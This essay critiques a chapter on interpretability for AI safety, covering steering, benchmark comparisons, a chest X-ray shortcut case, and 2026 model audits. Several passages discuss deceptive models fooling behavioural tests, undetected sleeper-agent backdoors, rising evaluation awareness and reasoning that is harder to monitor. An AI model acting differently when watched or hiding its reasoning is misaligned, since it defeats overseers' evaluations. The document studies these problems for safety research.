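*Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), groups the logit lens, probing, patching and circuit discovery as ways to locate the parts of a model that matter. It puts steering in a second group because the purpose of steering is to change behaviour.

To make a model more honest, for example, researchers first collect its activations on prompts that call for honest answers and on others that call for dishonest ones. In the simplest version, they subtract the average of the second set from the average of the first. This gives a direction $v$, which they add to the activations $x$ at a chosen layer as the model runs:

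$$v = \bar{x}_{\text{honest}} - \bar{x}_{\text{dishonest}}, \qquad x \leftarrow x + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value reverses the direction. Representation engineering applies the same idea to traits such as honesty and bias.

In Salle and Segerie's first example, researchers steer GPT-2 towards love. The model usually completes "I hate you because" with an insult, but when steered it writes "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Steering clearly changes the output, though the new ending makes no sense as a reason for hating someone.

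Steering is also weaker evidence than patching about what a model normally uses. Patching inserts activations that the model produced on another input, but a strong steering vector can push the model into a state it would never reach on its own. The resulting change in behaviour shows that the direction can influence the model, not that the model normally relies on it.

### How well does steering work?

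Salle and Segerie suggest steering as a way to make models more truthful, less toxic and harder to jailbreak, but they don't compare it with simply asking the model to behave differently. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark published two months after the chapter's last update, makes that comparison. The task is to get a model to work a given concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. An AI judge gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

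$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{\text{concept}} + \frac{1}{\text{instruction}} + \frac{1}{\text{fluency}}}$$

It counts as zero if any of the three is zero, so steering can't score well by repeating the concept in nonsense. The average results were:

| Method | Score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, which trains a small edit to the activations | 0.741 |
| LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights | 0.615 |
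| ReFT-r1, which trains a single steering direction | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages, as in the formula for $v$ | 0.239 |
| SAE features | 0.165 |
| LAT, a method from representation engineering | 0.127 |

The difference between averages did much better at detecting concepts. A direction that is good for detecting a concept can therefore be poor for controlling it.

These scores undermine any assumption that steering gives better control just because it acts directly on the model's internals. But they don't rule out every use that Salle and Segerie have in mind. *AxBench* tests whether a model brings up a topic, not whether it tells the truth. Prompting also depends on the model's cooperation, which a developer can't count on if the model is deceptive.

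Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that *AxBench* was unfair to SAEs. Steering with an SAE usually means fixing one unit at a chosen value $\alpha$. If the unit's natural activation is $f_i(x)$ and its direction is $W^{\text{dec}}_i$, this amounts to

$$x \leftarrow x + (\alpha - f_i(x))\, W^{\text{dec}}_i$$

The result depends on choosing a unit that matches the concept. *AxBench* relied on existing labels written by language models. Jørgensen and Hansen instead compared the units' activity on posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums with the tags users gave those posts, such as "baseball". They also adjusted the strength for each unit, whereas *AxBench* used one setting for all units.

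With these changes, SAEs came close to the LoRA score from *AxBench*, though they still trailed prompting. The SAE and LoRA scores aren't fully comparable, because Jørgensen and Hansen tested the SAEs on their own concepts but took the LoRA score from the original benchmark. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts than on the original ones, so LoRA might have too. But SAEs nearly caught up with prompting on the part of the score that measures whether the concept appears, which is evidence that easier concepts don't fully explain the improvement.

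They had also filtered the units by how strongly each one affects the model's output. Dropping this filter made only a modest difference, so labels based on reading alone were a surprisingly good guide to what the units would do when steered. Jørgensen and Hansen still call steering controlled damage to the model. They consider it less useful in finished products than in research, where it can confirm that a feature's label is right.

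## What does the chapter say interpretability can and cannot do for safety?

Salle and Segerie open CeSIA's chapter with more ambitious uses for these tools than checking a feature's label. They describe four hopes for how interpretability could help with safety, drawing on a 2022 list by Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind. They also describe four end goals, each a different version of success.

### Four hopes

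The first hope is that interpretability will give people better grounds for trusting models. For example, a doctor could have more reason to rely on a model's diagnosis after seeing which parts of a scan, or which concepts, led to it. The explanation must accurately describe how the model reached the diagnosis, as well as being plausible to the doctor.

Developers might also edit a model to erase dangerous knowledge, such as the steps for making a virus. They would have to find every place where the model stores that knowledge and remove it without damaging related knowledge of ordinary biology.

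A third use is to detect bad behaviour that ordinary tests miss, which works only if the tools find faults that nobody thought to look for. Finally, Salle and Segerie write that "some hope" to predict the abilities and risks of larger models by understanding current ones. This would require patterns that hold as models grow, and the chapter includes no example of a successful prediction.

### The chest X-ray example

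The chapter does give an example for detection, a model that classified chest X-rays using marks on the image instead of the lungs. According to the chapter, researchers used interpretability tools to identify the fault and correct it. They did use the tools to identify the fault, but not to correct it.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks to detect COVID-19, copying the approach of recently published systems. They took 408 positive X-rays from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. A network could therefore use any consistent difference between the two sources, instead of signs of the disease, to classify the X-rays.

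The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. To find out why, the researchers made saliency maps, which score how much each pixel contributed to the answer. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the corners of the image, the diaphragm and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. The researchers then swapped these letters between a positive and a negative image. The odds of COVID-19 that the network gave fell about 280-fold for the positive image and rose about a million-fold for the negative one, significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

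This is a good case for interpretability, partly because tests at other hospitals can't catch every shortcut, a reason Salle and Segerie leave out. Some shortcuts work at those hospitals too. For example, networks can still work out a patient's sex from an X-ray at a new hospital and use it to guess who is likely to be ill.

But DeGrave and colleagues didn't report a corrected model. When they trained networks on X-rays from one region of Spain, the networks again performed worse on outside images, and simpler networks had the same problem. The 2021 journal version, which the chapter cites, still listed better data and more clinically relevant labels as recommendations. Lee told the Allen School (2021), her department at the University of Washington, that preventing such shortcuts was "going to take some more work".

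The example also has little to do with the rest of the chapter, because its list of approaches omits saliency maps and other attribution methods.

### Four end goals

*Enumerative safety* means listing everything a model represents and removing whatever is dangerous. It requires a complete list, a way to recognise the dangerous items, and a way to remove them that leaves the rest of the model working. Anthropic's researchers found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet and still described the set as incomplete.

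*Retargeting the search* is less demanding in that researchers wouldn't need to understand the whole model. They would find where it represents its goal and replace that goal with a better one. This would only work if the model kept its goal in one place, separate from the machinery that pursues it. A model that runs on a collection of habits learned in training may have no such place. Researchers would also need to express the new goal in the form the model uses internally.

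*Relaxed adversarial training* starts from a familiar method. In ordinary adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train it to handle them. Some important inputs are hard to write, such as convincing evidence that the model could now seize power unobserved. The relaxed version therefore searches for harmful changes to the activations. If $h(x)$ stands for the activations on input $x$, and $L_\theta$ measures how badly a model with weights $\theta$ behaves, a simplified form is

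$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_x \left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} L_\theta\big(h(x)+\delta\big)\right]$$

The inner step finds the most damaging change $\delta$ up to size $\varepsilon$. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model behaves acceptably despite this change. If $\varepsilon$ is too small, the search may never reach the dangerous state, and if it is too large, training is wasted on states that no real input could produce. Salle and Segerie suggest using interpretability to find the directions for traits such as corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) and testing those directly.

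*Mechanistic anomaly detection* flags answers that a model gives for unusual reasons, without explaining those reasons. Researchers need a set of trusted cases to compare against, and the method will treat any fault hidden in that set as normal. They also need to distinguish a suspicious process from a harmless response to an unfamiliar question.

### The critique and its source

Salle and Segerie then warn that few people use these tools in practice, that the tools' quality is hard to judge, and that many of them don't suit the largest models. They promise more detail in the chapter's last section, but the four bullets there don't mention quality or scale.

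Each bullet matches an argument in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Charbel-Raphaël, 2023), a long essay that Segerie posted under his first name in August 2023. He began it as a reply to Nanda's list, which he and Salle later used for the chapter's hopes.

The first bullet is that interpretability has little practical use, especially in industry. In the essay, Segerie wrote that he had never seen anyone in industry use Grad-CAM, a well-known way of highlighting the important parts of an image. He also repeated a point from Stephen Casper, another critic of the field, that nobody had publicly reported using an interpretability technique in a leading product such as ChatGPT.

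The bullet on enumerative safety is vaguer than the original argument. If a unit in the network responds to guns, the model might be dangerous, or it might just recognise guns. Segerie concluded that a single feature isn't good or bad in itself, just as one can't judge a substance's danger from its individual atoms. Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, may depend on harmless information such as the date, and removing that information would make the model worse at ordinary work.

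The third bullet is a warning that interpretability could make models more capable without making them safer. As evidence, Segerie said that research on induction heads, which help a model continue patterns from earlier in a text, had already led to better architectures. Engineers had also used a method much like the logit lens to make models run faster. He feared that useful findings would be too dangerous to publish.

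According to the last bullet, evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and fine-tuning often work better than interpretability. In the essay, Segerie said more bluntly that researchers would probably do better without interpretability, whatever their goal. He was thinking mainly of deception, which he expected developers to discover by ordinary prompting. He also thought the first models capable of a serious plot would probably have to write out their reasoning in English, where people could read it.

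The chapter omits what may be his best argument, which he took from Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher. A model might behave well under supervision because that is generally a good way to gain influence, without any plan for later. An inspector would then find no deceptive thought, however good the tools, because the model wouldn't have had one yet.

### Segerie's second thoughts

Around January 2025, about two months after the chapter's last update, Segerie reviewed his essay for the forum LessWrong's look back at the posts of 2023. He graded his old claims by how likely he now thought he was to have been right:

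| Claim in 2023 | Chance of being right |
|---|---|
| Interpretability is not a good predictor of future systems | over 90% |
| Relaxed adversarial training is promising | 70–90% |
| It is probably better to do without interpretability | 30–70% |
| Auditing for deception with interpretability is out of reach | 30–70% |
| Researchers cannot list all of a model's features | 30–70% |
| Successful interpretability could do harm by helping capabilities | 10–30% |
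| Useful findings would be too dangerous to publish | under 10% |

Despite the middling grade, Segerie still leaned towards doing without interpretability. He called the claim "basically right" for the time being and couldn't name a mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods at a practical task on a realistic model. He later cited a case study that claimed this for steering with SAEs, though he suspected it was still a toy example.

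He was surprised by how well SAEs worked, and now thought that enumerative safety could be an endgame. He still saw a serious gap. If researchers train an SAE on a sleeper agent's ordinary behaviour, the backdoor never fires, so the SAE cannot learn a feature for it. He had also become more hopeful that representation engineering would give developers better control than prompting, but the *AxBench* results, which came out at about the same time, are a reason to doubt that.

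The biggest change concerns capabilities. Within a few months, Segerie, who co-wrote the chapter, had largely withdrawn the warning in its third bullet. He thought he had probably been wrong about the harm, since interpretability hadn't significantly boosted capabilities so far, though he wouldn't be very surprised if it one day led to a much more efficient kind of model.

### Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected to the essay's whole approach in a comment soon after it appeared, arguing that it was a mistake to judge new scientific research by the uses people can foresee. He said that nobody could have listed the applications of electricity before knowing what it was, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy on practical grounds. Segerie wanted AI that is safe by design, but Ngo thought this required understanding what happens inside neural networks.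 Ngo agreed that too many junior researchers were probably choosing interpretability.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind also saw interpretability as a bet on uses that are hard to predict, but he favoured trying the tools on practical problems along the way, because researchers who don't really understand a model will then fail visibly.

Ngo's argument is a good reason to fund the research, and Segerie later conceded that he had undervalued understanding for its own sake. But the same argument could be made for almost any basic science, so it doesn't settle how much to spend. It also doesn't help a developer who has to decide now whether a model is safe to release.

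### Amodei and Hendrycks

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that such decisions will increasingly require looking inside the model. Deception is hard to detect from behaviour because a deceptive model would try to behave well. He compared the problem to trying to find out whether people are terrorists by asking them.

Amodei wanted an "MRI for AI", a scan that would reveal most kinds of fault, and expected one within five to ten years. His company, Anthropic, aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. As evidence of progress, he described an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. This shows that the tools can be useful, though not that the teams needed them. Amodei acknowledged a gap between theory and practical value.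 Anthropic also had a commercial interest in interpretability, because it hoped to sell AI to industries that require explanations.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, replied a month later in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). He argued that large models are complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following every molecule. He thought it unlikely that anyone could reduce a model's weights, which can take up terabytes, to a paragraph a person can understand. A simplified account would also leave out the unusual cases, where much of the danger lies.

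Hendrycks also listed disappointing results. In one case, DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how a model with 70 billion parameters did a single task, but their explanation became less accurate when they slightly changed the task's format. He called the returns on interpretability "roughly nonexistent" and recommended representation engineering, which he had helped to develop.

Hendrycks's argument about length assumes too high a standard, because nobody has to hold the whole explanation in mind. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, had sketched a more realistic standard in a comment on Segerie's essay. For a model with a trillion parameters, he imagined an explanation of at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages, that people could query. This standard avoids Hendrycks's objection but is hardly easier to meet. Greenblatt wanted researchers to be able to explain almost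 any randomly chosen part of the model, and thought they were very far from doing so.

### Audits in 2026

A year later, interpretability had found a practical use in checking models before release. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their method for turning activations into text to investigate why early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a native Russian speaker, despite the English prompt. This led the team to faulty training data, in which the prompts were in English but the responses were still in other languages. This is a better example of detection than the chest X-rays because the tool helped trace a fault in a commercial model to its source.

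The descriptions can also be wrong. For a text about a historical dynasty, they might mention a king who doesn't appear in it. The team therefore looks for themes that recur over several tokens. It also tested the method on a deliberately misaligned model from an earlier study. AI agents with access to the descriptions were better at finding the root cause of the misalignment than agents with other tools, and could find it without seeing the training data responsible.

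Interpretability was also used in the safety assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mythos 5.2 has the same underlying model as the generally available Fable 5.2, which has stronger safeguards against misuse. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the Mythos 5.2 system card, the safety report that accompanies the model. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts from the behavioural audit, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10 for signs that the model knew it was being tested. A score of 6 or more meant that this awareness seemed to shape a concrete choice.

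| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures undermine the chapter's last bullet. Evaluations and red-teaming are less reliable if the model detects the test and changes its behaviour in response, and behaviour alone may not reveal that this has happened. But the figures don't show whether Mythos 5.2 behaved better or worse as a result. As cheema complains, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect, so readers can't tell how far to discount the audit.

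Behaviour still matters a great deal in these assessments. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment causes a catastrophe from "very low" to "low", citing its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

Segerie's preferred alternative in 2023 was to read a model's written reasoning, which has since become less dependable. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team at Anthropic now works mainly on catching misalignment that models don't put into words and on tracing the causes of bad behaviour, and also does some basic science.

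Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda named Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as one of his influences. As his team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it now tries to solve safety problems directly, and it measures its progress by experiment. Both teams have thus accepted much of Segerie's demand that researchers work back from a safety problem, but they have rejected his advice to do without interpretability.

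Hendrycks was right to doubt that complete reverse-engineering would produce useful results soon, but his assessment of what interpretability research has achieved is out of date. The tool that traced the language fault in Opus 4.6 also supports part of his case, because it describes a whole activation vector at once without first breaking the network into parts.
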